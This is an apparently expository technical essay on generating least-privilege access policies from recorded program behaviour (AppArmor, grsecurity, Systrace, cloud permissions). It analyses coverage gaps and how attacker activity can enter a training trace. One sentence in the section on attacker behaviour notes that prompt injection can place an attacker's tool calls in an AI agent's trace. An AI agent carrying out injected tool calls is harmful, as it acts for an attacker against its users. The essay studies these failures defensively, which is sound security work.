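Two presses expose the host key. A third also exposes the data of every other service that keeps its files in `/var/lib`, subject to ordinary Unix permissions. The administrator can also type a pattern. The tool checks that it matches the recorded path, but `/**`, which covers almost the whole file system, would pass.

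Accepting a broad pattern saves the administrator work. Once `/var/lib/app/**` is in the profile, the tool does not prompt for files such as `b27c.tmp` and `index.db`, and it deletes older rules that the pattern makes redundant. A later reviewer will see one line for the whole directory, with no sign that the program used only two of its subdirectories.

The default answer is to allow an access recorded in complain mode and to deny one recorded in enforcing mode. Denying adds a rule that refuses the access and stops the kernel from logging it. If an administrator accepts the default denial for an access the program needs, the program stays broken and the cause no longer appears in the log. Choosing "ignore" leaves the profile unchanged, so the denials keep appearing.

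The tool also gives each prompt a severity rating, with 10 the most dangerous, based on a list of sensitive paths and capabilities. A high rating can alert an administrator to a request for the password file. But the rating applies only to the recorded access, so it doesn't warn the administrator when a pattern chosen for a harmless temporary file would also cover a key.

### Knowledge that AppArmor's developers supply

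The shared bundles, called abstractions, group the files needed for common tasks, such as checking passwords or drawing windows. SUSE's *Profile components and syntax* justifies them by saying that a program that needs one of the files also needs the others, depending on how the machine is configured. A trace of one program on one machine couldn't show this. The tools never suggest "program chunks", a related kind of bundle, because each chunk suits only one suite of programs. Currently, all the chunks are for the Postfix mail server.

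Administrators and distributors can add knowledge of their own in a configuration file, which AppArmor's *logprof.conf* documents. Each line in its `[globs]` section pairs a regular expression with a replacement. When part of a recorded path fits the expression, the tool substitutes the replacement and adds the result to its suggestions. The manual page gives this example:

`^/proc/\d+/ = /proc/*/`

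Linux publishes information about each running process in a directory named after the process's number, and a program gets a new number every time it starts. A literal rule would therefore stop working at the next start. The pattern fixes this, but it also covers the directories of other processes, which a program that only looks up its own status doesn't need. For the example program, an administrator could add this line:

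`/var/lib/app/sessions/[^\/]+\.tmp$ = /var/lib/app/sessions/*.tmp`

The tool would then propose the right pattern for every session file and preselect it unless a shorter pattern also matched. Somebody still has to know that the names vary, just as Provos had to know about `mkstemp` before editing his Systrace rule.

A person editing the profile by hand can limit a broad pattern by more than the file name. The rule `owner /var/lib/app/** rw` applies only to files owned by the account the program runs under, so it would exclude a host key owned by root. According to SUSE's guide, the tools cannot write variables such as `@{HOME}`, so a person has to add them.

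There is no choice of pattern for network access, because the log entries contain only the address family and the type of connection. A learned rule such as `network inet stream` therefore permits that type of connection to any computer. Systrace's policy for `ls` similarly lacks detail about `ioctl` because it was never recorded.

When the program starts another program, the tool asks which rules the new one should follow. The new program can run under its own profile, inherit the parent's, run unconfined or not run at all. The tool preselects the program's own profile if there is one, failing that inheritance, and failing that refusal. It never preselects the unconfined option. The configuration file narrows these choices for particular programs. It rules out a separate profile for `/bin/bash`, because things would "very likely be painfully broken" with one, and it allows `mount` only to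 run unconfined or not at all. With inheritance, a helper program's accesses end up in the parent's profile, much as the shell's accesses ended up in the rules for syslog-ng under SELinux.

### How gradm turns a log into a policy

Grsecurity's full-system learning covers all the programs on a machine at once, without prompting the administrator about individual files. The administrator starts it with `gradm -F -L` and the name of a log file, uses the machine normally, and then runs the same command with `-O` to write a policy. The policy has a role for each user or group and, within each role, a "subject" for each program or set of programs with its own rules. In *Increasing Performance and Granularity in Role-Based Access Control Systems*, Spengler says he aimed for a system that needs as little manual configuration as possible.

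Gradm works through the log in several passes:

1. It sorts the recorded accesses by user and group and reduces the result to a set of roles.
2. It reads the log again to decide which programs get their own subjects.
3. It collects the file accesses of one subject at a time, as the source file *gradm fulllearn pass3* shows, and reduces them to a shorter list of rules.

The reduction treats the recorded paths as a directory tree and replaces groups of files with the directory that contains them. The function names in *gradm func* show that this happens in three stages. In *gradm_learn.c*, Spengler's related code for learning the rules of a single role or subject reduces files, then reduces network addresses in a similar way, and then runs a security check on the result.

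A real case from 2005 closely resembles `/var/lib/app`. The mail filter amavis creates temporary directories under `/var/lib/amavis`, each with the date and time in its name. Schiffbauer (2005), in *learn_config*, a message to the grsecurity mailing list, complained that the learned policy had separate entries for these directories, even though he had told gradm to favour reduction there. Spengler (2005) answered that the setting didn't guarantee a full reduction, which "depends on the heuristics/graph analysis". Amavis had only read many of the files in the path or checked whether they existed, so gradm had kept those paths separate. Spengler promised a stronger setting, and grsecurity now has one.

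The amavis policy also granted read, write, create and delete permission (`rwcd`) on all of `/var/lib/amavis`. That line covered the directories for future messages, so the filter would probably have kept working, and the extra entries were mostly clutter. But grsecurity applies the most specific rule that matches a path. The filter therefore had read-only access to `part-00001`, a file it had used in training, but could read, change or delete any unrecorded file in `/var/lib/amavis`, including a host key if one were stored there.

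### The learn_config file

Administrators adjust the reduction with a file called *learn_config*, which grsecurity supplies with a long list of default settings. Its main directives are these:

| Directive | Effect | Some default paths |
|---|---|---|
| `always-reduce-path` | Replaces everything below the path with the path itself | `/tmp`, `/var/tmp`, `/usr/share/zoneinfo` |
| `high-reduce-path` | Makes a reduction more likely | `/var/lib`, `/proc`, `/usr/bin` |
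| `dont-reduce-path` | Rules out a reduction to this path | `/`, `/home`, `/var` |
| `protected-path` | Gives any process that modifies the path its own subject | `/etc`, `/usr`, `/var` |
| `read-protected-path` | Gives any process that reads the path its own subject | `/etc/shadow`, `/etc/ssh`, `/boot` |
| `high-protected-path` | Hides the path from every process that did not access it directly | `/etc/ssh`, `/var/log`, `/boot` |
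| `inherit-learn` | Assigns the accesses of a script's helper programs to the script | `/etc/cron.daily`, `/etc/init.d` |

With these defaults, the example program gets its own subject because it writes below `/var`. The setting for `/var/lib` favours merging its files, so the result will probably be one rule for `/var/lib/app` that also covers the host key. An administrator who foresees this can add the line `high-protected-path /var/lib/app/keys`. The policy will then hide the key, because the program did not open it during training. If the program does need the key, for example to renew a certificate once a year, the renewal will fail.

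The file doesn't support regular expressions, so an administrator can't use it to specify `sessions/*.tmp`. The nearest equivalent is `always-reduce-path /var/lib/app/sessions`, which permits everything in that directory. By default, a program that uses one temporary file in `/tmp` gets access to all of `/tmp`, whereas Provos's edited Systrace rule covered only names that begin with `conf`.

Spengler says in *Some questions concerning RBAC and full system learning* (wopp, 2013) that the always-reduce and inherit-learn rules are the only settings that affect the log itself. Gradm applies them before it writes the log to disk, to save space. Administrators can therefore change most of the other settings and generate a new policy from the same log, without another training run. However, they cannot recover the individual file names that an always-reduce rule removed.

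Spengler also explained that accesses go into a role's default subject when they don't involve a protected path. `/home` is not on the default list of protected paths. Several programs that write only to a user's home directory could therefore share one set of permissions, and an intruder who compromised one would have the permissions of all. An administrator can prevent this by protecting the relevant directories before generating the policy.

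`inherit-learn` resolves an ambiguity in the log about which program needs a permission. Suppose a nightly script uses `rm` to delete old system logs. If gradm assigned those deletions to `rm`, then `rm` could delete system logs whenever root ran it. The directive assigns them to the script instead. `no-learn` leaves a process unrestricted, and `inherit-no-learn` does the same for the process and every program it starts. According to grsecurity's *gradm3 changelog*, Spengler added an `inherit-no-learn` entry in August 2016 for `/etc/cron.daily/apt`, the daily job of a software package manager. An intruder who could alter that job would escape the learned policy.

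Some rules in the finished policy do not come from the trace. ShenXianMountain (2016), in *learning nothing*, added `-O` too early and so generated a policy from an empty log. The policy still contained an administrator's role with full access, a role for shutting down the machine, and a list of hidden paths that Spengler had decided in advance were sensitive, including `/boot`, `/etc/ssh` and the kernel's memory.

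### Do learned policies beat hand-written ones?

Grsecurity repeats Spengler's claim that learned policies are better than hand-written ones, but qualifies it with "in most cases". It also advertises its heuristics as "predicting future access needs". Users' reports are mixed.

mrspaghetti (2012), in *RBAC learning mode question*, enabled a learned policy without editing it and had to cut the machine's power to regain control. The user had not been sure whether ordinary `sudo` commands, which run with root's rights, counted as administrative work. Spengler replied that nearly everything done as root should take place under the separate admin role during training. Otherwise the policy would permit the same actions to an attacker who had become root.

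In *hardened-sources Role-based Access Control (RBAC)*, a Gentoo administrator recommends recording for about a week and reports that the learned policy "will get you pretty far". The policy then blocks things that never happened in that week. A typical example is a login from a new address, because gradm also records which network addresses each role connects from and restricts the role to them. One line in `learn_config` turns this off. To fix a blocked action, the administrator puts a single subject back into learning mode and pastes its new rules into the policy.

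Large logs can also make rule generation very slow. In *Learning stuck at rsync*, Logsdon found that gradm had run for more than 16 hours without finishing the rules for rsync, a program that copies large numbers of files.

These reports describe policies that blocked too much or took too long to generate, so they don't directly contradict grsecurity's claim, which is about security. Users with working policies also have less reason to post. The claim is plausible for a whole machine, since few administrators would have the patience to write careful rules for every program. It is weaker for a single simple server, where a short list like Metzger's would be tighter than any directory reduction. The comparison also makes learning look slightly better than it is, because the best parts of a learned policy may be the protected paths that Spengler chose by hand. Newer public evidence is unlikely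 to settle the matter, since only customers now get the kernel patches. Debian dropped gradm in April 2023, according to its *News for package gradm2*.

### Gold's theorem and finite sets of paths

Every method so far relies on somebody's guess, whether an administrator's keystroke or a setting in a configuration file. Even a better algorithm may not be able to work out the right pattern from the trace alone. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learning of this kind, where the only examples are of what belongs to a set.

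In *Language Identification in the Limit*, Gold defines a language as a set of strings, so the set of paths that a program needs is a language too. A text for a language is an endless sequence of its strings, in any order and with any repetitions, in which every string appears at least once. After each string, the learner guesses a language. The learner identifies a language in the limit if, on every text for it, the guesses eventually settle on the correct answer and never change again. The theorem concerns classes of languages:

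No learner can identify in the limit every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

For any supposed learner, the proof constructs a text that defeats it. Let *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on be the strings of the infinite language. The text begins by repeating *x*₁ until the learner guesses {*x*₁}, which it must eventually do because *x*₁ repeated forever is a text for that finite language. The text then alternates *x*₁ and *x*₂ until the learner guesses {*x*₁, *x*₂}, then adds *x*₃, and continues in this way. The whole sequence includes every string, so it is a text for the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess. The argument holds however much computing power the learner has.

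Gold's theorem doesn't apply to file paths on a real machine. File names have a maximum length and a disk can hold only so many directories, so the number of possible paths is finite, though enormous. If paths could be arbitrarily long, `/var/lib/app/**` would be an infinite language, and the theorem would apply to a tool that had to be able to learn both this pattern and every finite list of files. Gold also showed that a learner can identify all finite languages by guessing the set of strings it has seen so far, which is what Systrace does when it copies a trace.

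That success comes too late to be useful in practice. If every session picks one of 65,536 names at random, a policy that copies the trace exactly needs about 765,000 sessions on average to include them all. At a thousand sessions a day, that takes about two years, and until then enforcement would block every new name. The theorem also requires an exactly correct answer on every possible text, so it doesn't rule out methods that are usually right or nearly right.

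### Why the choice has to come from outside the trace

A simpler argument applies to finite sets and to training runs of any realistic length. Two programs could produce the same trace during training even if one needs only its session files and `cache/index.db` while the other also needs `keys/host.key` once a year. A tool that uses only the trace must generate the same policy for both, so it will either expose the key to the program that doesn't need it or deny it to the program that does.

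An algorithm can learn quickly if its possible answers are restricted. For example, a tool might permit only whole directories and choose the smallest one that contains every recorded path. It would settle on `/var/lib/app/**` after recording the first session file and the cache file. That rule would be wrong for the example program, although it would be right for programs that use the whole directory. The tool learns quickly because it assumes that programs need whole directories, which the three recorded paths neither support nor refute.

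Testing a policy on more records of normal use is a good way to find missing rules, but it can't show that a rule is too broad. For example, someone could generate a policy from the first week of a log and count how many accesses in the second week it would have blocked. This could show whether gradm's heuristics predict future needs, but `/var/lib/app/**` would block no more accesses than any narrower pattern inside it.

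To detect an overly broad rule, a tool needs examples of accesses that it should not permit. Gold found that a learner can identify far larger classes of languages if an informant tells it which strings do not belong. AppArmor's and grsecurity's logs cannot provide such examples, because an access that never happened may be forbidden or merely rare. The `high-protected-path` lines in grsecurity's configuration provide some, since each one marks files that most programs should not see. Spengler designed the configuration around questions like "what information is sensitive?", which an owner can often answer without knowing how any program names its files.

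Other outside knowledge can show how much of a name varies. The program's source code may show that it generates session names at random, and its documentation may list the directories it uses. Several training runs would show that the four characters before `.tmp` change, but not whether the program will ever need another directory. The research systems that learn patterns for the arguments of AI agents' tool calls must also choose how far to generalise, with fewer established conventions to draw on.

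## Rare code paths that training does not reach

No choice of pattern helps when a program needs a resource it did not access during training. For the program in `/var/lib/app`, that could be the host key for a yearly certificate renewal. If the administrator records the program's behaviour in March and the renewal happens in October, the policy will deny access to the key.

Coverage is the share of a program's legitimate accesses that appeared in the training run. Each distinct access, meaning one operation on one resource, counts once, however often the program makes it. The web server that showed 32 of its 40 needed accesses had a coverage of 80%, whether the other 8 occur weekly or yearly.

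### Events that fall outside the recording

A training run tends to miss accesses that are triggered by an event rather than by daily use. The table gives the chance that a run starting on an arbitrary date includes such an event. The intervals are only examples.

| Event | 7-day run | 30-day run | One-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log rotation, every day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Certificate renewal, every 60 days | 12% | 50% | 100% |
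| Year-end job | 2% | 8% | 100% |
| Crash, at random, every two years on average | 1% | 4% | 39% |
| Use of an option that nobody has switched on yet | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Recording for longer helps capture scheduled events, helps less with random ones such as crashes, and does not help with unusual configurations. Bellovin's mail program contacts its second server only when the first is down, which is a random event. Kang and colleagues saw containers use `madvise` in some environments but not in others, which is a difference in configuration.

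Rare accesses are often important. A crashing program may write a report or start a debugger, and if the policy blocks this, the administrator loses the evidence of what went wrong. If the policy blocks a certificate renewal, the failure may go unnoticed until the old certificate expires and visitors can no longer connect.

An administrator can often trigger a rare event instead of waiting for it, by forcing a renewal, running the year-end job by hand, killing a process or disconnecting the first mail server. This is probably the easiest way to raise coverage, but it works only for events that somebody thinks of.

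### What the guides advise

SUSE tells administrators that "How much to exercise the program is up to you", as long as the program accesses every file it needs. That is the right goal, but an administrator could confirm it only by already knowing which files the program needs, which would make the training run unnecessary. SUSE also says that repeating the learning loop generates optimal profiles. As with Systrace's prompts, though, a lack of new questions is weak evidence that the profile covers anything beyond normal use. An older AppArmor guide from Novell gives the same advice almost word for word.

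Provos describes the result of automatic training as a base policy that covers a subset of the necessary actions, and relies on Systrace's prompts for the rest. This works for a mail program whose user is at the screen, but not for an overnight renewal job, when nobody is there to answer the prompts.

The Gentoo administrator's suggestion to train grsecurity for about a week is also a rule of thumb. None of this advice includes a way to measure how much a finished trace has missed.

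### The Good–Turing estimate

Statisticians have studied the same problem in a general form: after a sample of items, how likely is it that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen? Alan Turing found an answer while breaking German Enigma messages in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for it, which Good later forgot. The estimate is:

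chance that the next record is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

The ratio *f*₁ / *n* estimates the chance that the next access is of a kind not in the trace, where *n* is the number of recorded accesses and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. If a trace contains 10,000 accesses and 60 kinds appear only once, the estimate is 60 / 10,000, so there is about a 0.6% chance that a policy copied from the trace does not cover the next access.

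*Just Wing It* (2024) explains why this works by removing one record from the trace and treating the other 9,999 as the training run. The policy would not have covered the removed access if no other record is of the same kind, which is true of exactly 60 of the 10,000 records. Removing each record in turn gives an average failure rate of 0.6% for runs of 9,999 records, and one more record makes hardly any difference. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the formula on simulated Enigma keys. After 2,000 keys, 802 had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next key would be new was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 keys, 41.2% were new.

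The remaining 99.4% in the access example is the *sample coverage*, the share of future accesses that the trace covers. Sample coverage weights each kind of access by how often it occurs, so it can be far higher than coverage as defined above. The missing 0.6% might consist of 60 unseen kinds that each make up one access in 10,000, or of 6,000 unseen kinds that each make up one in a million. The formula does not distinguish these cases or show whether a missing access is a certificate renewal or a harmless probe.

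With a sample coverage of 99.4%, the policy would refuse about one access in 167 on average, and the chance of at least one refusal in the next 1,000 accesses is 99.8%. Programs often carry on without a refused access, so the 0.6% chance of a refusal is better read as an upper limit on the chance that the next access breaks something.

The estimate depends on which accesses count as the same kind. If 40 of the 60 single accesses are session files with random names, the rule `sessions/*.tmp` merges them into one kind that occurred 40 times. That leaves 20 single accesses and an estimate of 0.2%. An administrator could compare rules this way, but the estimate, like any test on normal use, always favours the broader rule.

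The formula also needs a log that records repetitions, which the learning tools often discard. SELinux's permissive mode logs each denial only once until its cache is reset. If every kind of access appears only once, *f*₁ equals *n* and the estimate is 100%, whatever the program does. AppArmor's complain mode stops logging accesses once the profile covers them, so the counts make sense only within a single round of recording.

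### The estimate in software testing

Of the method's uses so far, the closest to policy learning is in fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. When a fuzzer runs for a week without finding a flaw, its user has to ask how much remains undiscovered, much as after a training run that shows nothing new. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to a survey of insects in a rain forest, where the inputs are the insects caught and their paths through the program are the species. Rare species in the sample give information about the species still undiscovered.

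Böhme uses the Good–Turing estimate to put an upper bound on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input triggers a flaw when no earlier input has. An undiscovered flaw counts as a new species, so the chance of triggering it cannot exceed the chance of finding any new species. He tested the estimate on six open-source programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found reasonably low bias that shrank as the number of inputs grew. This was an advance on the view of Hamlet and Taylor, whom he cites as arguing that a fuzzer's failure to find a flaw justifies no confidence.

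His result applies only partly to access policies, because an administrator wants to know about months of real use, which may look quite different from the training run, rather than about further inputs from the same fuzzer.

### Bursts of accesses

The Good–Turing formula assumes that each record is an independent draw from the same source. Programs rarely behave that way, so the estimate can be far too low or far too high.

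Dividing the number of files that appear once in a trace by the number of accesses underestimates the chance that the next access goes to a new file when accesses repeat in runs. In an example adapted from *Next-token functional estimation* (2026), a program works through a very large supply of new files and accesses each one two, three or four times in a row, with equal probability. Only the first and last files can appear once in the trace, because the recording may cut off their repetitions. In a trace of 10,000 accesses, the estimate is therefore at most 2 / 10,000, or 0.02%. But a run lasts three accesses on average, so the true chance is about one in three. As the trace grows, the estimate approaches zero while the true chance stays about the same. *Just Wing It* proves that a similar error persists for a broader class of processes that tend to repeat their last state.

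The error goes the other way when one rare event brings many new accesses with it. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, construct a program with a common branch and a rarely used one that is about 1,000 steps long. After 99 test runs, 4 steps have occurred in only one run, and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th run enters the long branch. The number of single steps jumps to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. (Strictly, the formula now estimates the number of new steps per run.)

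They correct this by counting runs instead of steps, dividing the number of runs that contain at least one step seen in no other run by the total number of runs. In the example, the estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error was about one fifth of the Good–Turing error, and a tester who stopped at a fixed risk threshold would have wasted about a seventh as much time.

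An administrator could also make this estimate per day instead of per access. Suppose a server's log covers 30 days, and on 3 of them the server made some access that it made on no other day. The estimated chance that tomorrow will bring an access the policy does not cover is then 3 / 30, or about 10%. This is easier to act on than 0.6% per access, and it removes the effect of bursts within a day, though not the effect of a task that lasts several days.

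### Changing conditions

Neither method accounts for future behaviour that differs from the past. A trace recorded in November may contain no accesses that occur exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate for unseen accesses is zero, but the year-end job is certain to run on 31 December. Good–Turing assumes that an unseen access has a small probability of happening at any moment, whereas many of a server's rare accesses happen on scheduled dates.

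Fuzzing has a similar problem. Many fuzzers concentrate on inputs close to those that reached new code, so the chance of finding a particular error rises during the test. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this "adaptive bias" and propose estimators that correct for it. The correction is possible because the fuzzer's own strategy causes the change. Nobody has a comparable model of when an administrator will switch on a new feature, and a software update can suddenly change a program's accesses.

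The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning that the training run was too short, as it would be if 10% of recorded days included new behaviour. If none did, the policy fits ordinary days, but the administrator still has to consider tasks that run only on certain dates.

### Policies derived from program code

Code analysis examines the program's instructions without running them, so it doesn't have to wait for a rare branch to run. It covers a branch that runs once in ten years just as it covers one that runs every second.

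In *Authenticated System Calls* (2005), Rajagopalan, Hiltunen and colleagues built an installer that does this for compiled programs. It finds every system call in the program and works out which arguments are constants. It then rewrites the program so that each call carries its own rule and a cryptographic code that stops an intruder from altering the rule. The kernel checks the code and kills the program if the call doesn't fit the rule. To compare the results with learned policies, they ported the rule generator to OpenBSD, for which others had published Systrace policies made by training and then edited by hand.

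| Program | System calls in the code-derived policy | System calls in the Systrace policy |
|---|---|---|
| bison, which generates parsers | 31 | 24 |
| calc, a calculator | 51 | 24 |
| screen, which manages terminal sessions | 63 | 55 |

For bison, the code-derived policy permitted 15 calls that the Systrace policy did not. These include `socket`, `sendto` and `kill`, which are odd calls for a program that turns grammar files into source code. They probably come from library code that reports a serious error to the system log and then ends the program. If so, no normal training run would have recorded them, and the Systrace policy would have blocked the error report.

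Six calls appeared in the Systrace policy but not in the one from code analysis. Four of these differences arose because Systrace groups calls into `fsread` and `fswrite`, and a fifth, `mmap`, was only a difference in naming. The sixth, `close`, was a real mistake by the code analysis. The installer could not decode OpenBSD's unusual implementation of that call, although it warns the administrator when it fails to read part of a program.

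Rajagopalan and colleagues believe that most of the 15 extra calls are needed, and confirmed some of them by tracing real runs. They did not check them all, so the figures do not give the rate at which the Systrace policies omit needed calls. The comparison covers only three programs and does not report how thoroughly anyone had exercised them. It does show that hand-edited, published policies lacked calls that the programs make.

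Their claim that calls found by training are, by definition, never unneeded is true only if "needed" means "used", and Loupe's tests showed how much the two can differ.

### Breadth and omission

Code analysis errs towards breadth because it has to allow for everything the program might do. It often cannot determine whether a branch can ever run, or which function a program will call when the address is computed at run time, so it has to include every possibility to avoid breaking the program. It also includes calls made by library functions that are present in the program but serve features nobody on the machine uses. The approach fails almost entirely for an interpreter, such as a command shell, because the script determines what happens and the interpreter's code can do nearly anything.

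Tracing tends to leave things out because it records only what happened. For whole system calls, it therefore gives a lower limit on what a program can do, and the code-derived method gives an upper limit. If both methods worked correctly, the number of system calls calc can make is between the 24 in its trained policy and the 51 in its code-derived one, and could be near either end of that range.

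File names can be hard to determine from a program's code. Rajagopalan and colleagues' installer could determine between 28% and 34% of all the system-call arguments in bison, calc, screen and the archiving program tar. The rest depended on things like user input or the results of earlier calls. If a program reads the location of its data from a configuration file, its code doesn't contain a name such as `/var/lib/app` that a rule could use, but a trace does.

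The two methods therefore complement each other. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest using the code-derived policy as a template, which an administrator then completes with recorded values and knowledge of the application. AppArmor already does a little of this. Before recording starts, aa-autodep runs `ldd`, which lists the shared libraries a program uses, and builds an approximate profile from the result. This profile covers only the program's libraries, so the training run must supply the rest.

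The differences between the two lists are also useful. A call that appears in the code but not in the trace points to a part of the program that training did not reach. The administrator can look for the feature that makes the call, exercise it and record again, or decide that the machine will never use it. A call that appears in the trace but not in the code suggests a mistake in the analysis, as with `close`, or code that entered the running program from somewhere else.

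Some calls will remain doubtful. Systrace's rule language could permit the traced calls, deny those in neither list, and permit and log the doubtful ones. Code-based filters for Linux, such as sysfilter, Confine and Chestnut, mainly deal with whole system calls, where the analysis is strongest. Deciding which files a program may open still requires a trace or a person.

### How long to record: evidence from cloud permissions

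Cloud services have produced better data on the length of the training run than any of the four Unix tools, because they log every request with its user and time. The subjects are mostly people rather than programs, but the policies are generated the same way, by granting the access that appears in the log and refusing the rest.

Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, used 4.7 million log entries covering 38 users over 16 months in a software company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The company gave its users full permissions, so access restrictions did not limit the actions in the log. The average active user performed about 66 different actions in the first month and 168 over the full period. The second average includes more people, and some may have changed jobs, but a month's record evidently contains well under half of what these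 users eventually did.

Sanders and Yue generated policies from one period of the log and tested them on the next. They measured the share of later requests that a policy would have allowed and the share of unused permissions that it would have granted. A simple method from their earlier *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* gives each user exactly the permissions that user used during the observation window. As they lengthened this window from 3 to 120 days, the policies generally allowed a larger share of later requests but also granted a larger share of unused permissions.

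Their newer method looks for patterns in the attributes of requests, such as the user, the service and the region, and writes rules that cover whole groups of requests. They summarised the balance between the two errors in a score whose maximum is 1:

| Observation window | Score |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9963 |
| 15 days | 0.9985 |
| 30 days | 0.9993 |
| 45 days | 0.9991 |
| 60 days | 0.9987 |

The score peaks at 30 days, but the differences are tiny. With 30 days of data, the pattern method could allow more of the later requests than the simple method did with 120 days, so good generalisation helped more than three extra months of recording.

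Like sample coverage, these scores mostly reflect common accesses and barely reflect rare ones. Sanders and Yue count every request, so an action that a user performs a thousand times a day weighs a thousand times more than one performed once. A policy that blocked a single yearly renewal among a million requests would lose a millionth of that part of its score.

They also removed requests made by programs, which were so consistent that accurate policies could be generated directly from the logs. This is encouraging for policy learning on servers, where most activity comes from programs. But the result would look the same if rare events had not happened yet, or were too few to affect it.

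Cloud tools nevertheless assume that permissions not used within a fixed period are not needed. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, which describes a technique for tightening AWS policies, assumes that a policy should allow no more than the requests observed over a period such as 90 days. *TTL as a Service* (2018) describes a system at the review site Yelp that revokes any permission its holder has not used within a set number of days. Yelp acknowledges that it is hard to choose when to revoke a permission that is new or that people use infrequently or irregularly.

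A policy generated from a rolling 90-day window will always lose a permission used once a year before it is needed again. A 13-month window would keep that permission, but it would also keep every permission that people stopped needing in the past year and give an intruder's requests more time to enter the record. A person who finds a permission missing can usually ask for it back, but for an unattended renewal job, it is safer for the owner to list the yearly events and grant the access they need by hand.

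## Attacker behaviour recorded during training

Provos asks policy writers to cover all code paths and also to keep abnormal behaviour out of the training run. These demands conflict because covering more code paths can require a longer run, which is more likely to include an attack. If intruders break into a server at random, once a year on average, the chance that a run includes a break-in is 2% for a 7-day run, 8% for a 30-day run and 63% for a one-year run.

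Provos's clean-training assumption is that the application "does not contain malicious code" and "operates only with benign data". Otherwise, he warns, the policy might permit undesirable actions. This warning is understated, because Systrace's automatic mode permits every new call, whoever caused it.

Training can record an attacker's behaviour even when the program itself isn't malicious. If a web server doesn't properly check the file names in requests, one crafted request can make it read the list of user accounts. The policy generator then records the access and writes a rule allowing it, even though nobody has taken over the server. Prompt injection can similarly put an attacker's tool calls into an AI agent's trace.

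### A program compromised before recording

Suppose an intruder installs a back door in a web server in February, and the administrator starts recording in March. If the back door contacts the intruder's computer every hour, the connection appears in the trace more often than log rotation does. Systrace writes a rule allowing connections to that one address, while AppArmor's rule allows the same type of connection to any computer. If the back door is a separate program that writes below `/var`, grsecurity's full-system learning may give it its own subject with the permissions it used.

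Enforcement then limits the back door to roughly what it did during training, which gives some protection against new uses. But its usual activity produces no denial records, so the administrator may take the lack of denials as a sign that the policy is correct.

Schreuders and colleagues came closest to testing this case, with a Trojan-horse game. Most participants who had an enforced AppArmor policy for the game had allowed it to read the file of encrypted passwords.

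### An attack in recording mode

In recording mode an attack meets no resistance from the policy, so the trace can contain all of it. Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in Apache during an AppArmor training run, starts a command shell and reads a database password from `/srv/app/db.conf`. An administrator who accepts the default answers ends up with these rules among the legitimate ones:

- `/bin/bash ix` lets Apache start the shell under Apache's own profile.
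- `/srv/app/db.conf r` lets Apache, and any shell it starts, read the password.

Even if the administrator later installs an update that repairs the flaw, the rules remain, and an intruder who gets in through a different flaw can use the shell straight away. Administrators usually record a server because it faces the network, which also makes it a likely target.

### A blocked attack that becomes a rule

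In the third case, the policy refuses an intruder's access and logs the attempt, and an administrator later runs audit2allow on the log. The generated rules authorise the prohibited operation, which O'Reilly gives as an example of how people go wrong by accepting the tool's output blindly. The same attempt may work after the administrator loads the module.

The resulting rule can be narrower than one from recording mode, because a refusal often ends the attempt. If SELinux stops an intruder from checking the status of the password file, audit2allow grants only the status check, which is of little use to the intruder. The danger grows if the administrator keeps adding a rule after each denial, because each new attempt gets one step further and the next module grants that step too. Some attack programs also continue after a refusal and try many resources, so a single run can add many requests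 to the log.

There seems to be no published account of a learning tool turning an intruder's access into an enforced rule. In the third case, the first step, in which SELinux restricts an exploit, is well attested. Red Hat cites several examples, including an exploit against the management software OpenPegasus. The second step, in which the resulting denial is turned into a rule, would be hard to document, because an unneeded permission causes no symptom and an administrator who found one could not easily tell who had caused the original denial. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, and it means nobody can say how often it does.

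### Clean traces for anomaly detectors

Researchers have studied the same problem more closely in anomaly detection. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) builds a database of the short sequences of system calls that a program normally makes. If an attack occurs while the sequences are being collected, its sequences enter the database as normal, and the detector misses the same attack later.

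Hofmeyr and colleagues offered two ways to keep attacks out of the training data. One is to record in the real environment while watching it very carefully, and the other is to record in an isolated environment where no intrusion can happen. They chose the first for `lpr`, the program that sends files to a printer, which they traced for two weeks on 77 computers at MIT. The only attack on `lpr` they knew of needed 1,000 print jobs in close succession, and the system never had more than 200 a day, so any such attack would have been obvious. They acknowledged that this did not guarantee clean data and that the problem is much harder when nobody knows what the attack looks like.

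Cleaning the data afterwards is the alternative. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), did this for detectors that examine the contents of network packets. Their method assumes that any particular attack is confined to a small part of a long recording:

1. They cut 300 hours of traffic into 100 slices of three hours and trained a small model, or micro-model, on each slice.
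2. Every micro-model then voted on each packet in the next 100 hours of traffic, labelling it normal or abnormal.
3. They discarded a packet if the share of "abnormal" votes exceeded a threshold *V*, and trained the final detector on the remaining packets.

If an attack appears in 10 of the 100 slices, about 90 micro-models were trained without it and vote against it, so its score is about 0.90. With *V* at 0.35, the method removes it. An attack that appears in more than 65 slices scores below 0.35 and stays in the data.

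The table shows the share of attack packets that two detectors, Anagram and Payl, recognised in a further 100 hours of traffic to three servers.

| Detector and training data | Server www1 | Server www | Server lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, uncleaned data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anagram, uncleaned data plus signatures of known attacks | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| Anagram, cleaned data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
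| Anagram, cleaned data, with one attack planted in every slice | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Payl, uncleaned data | 0% | 40% | 64% |
| Payl, cleaned data | 77% | 61% | 87% |

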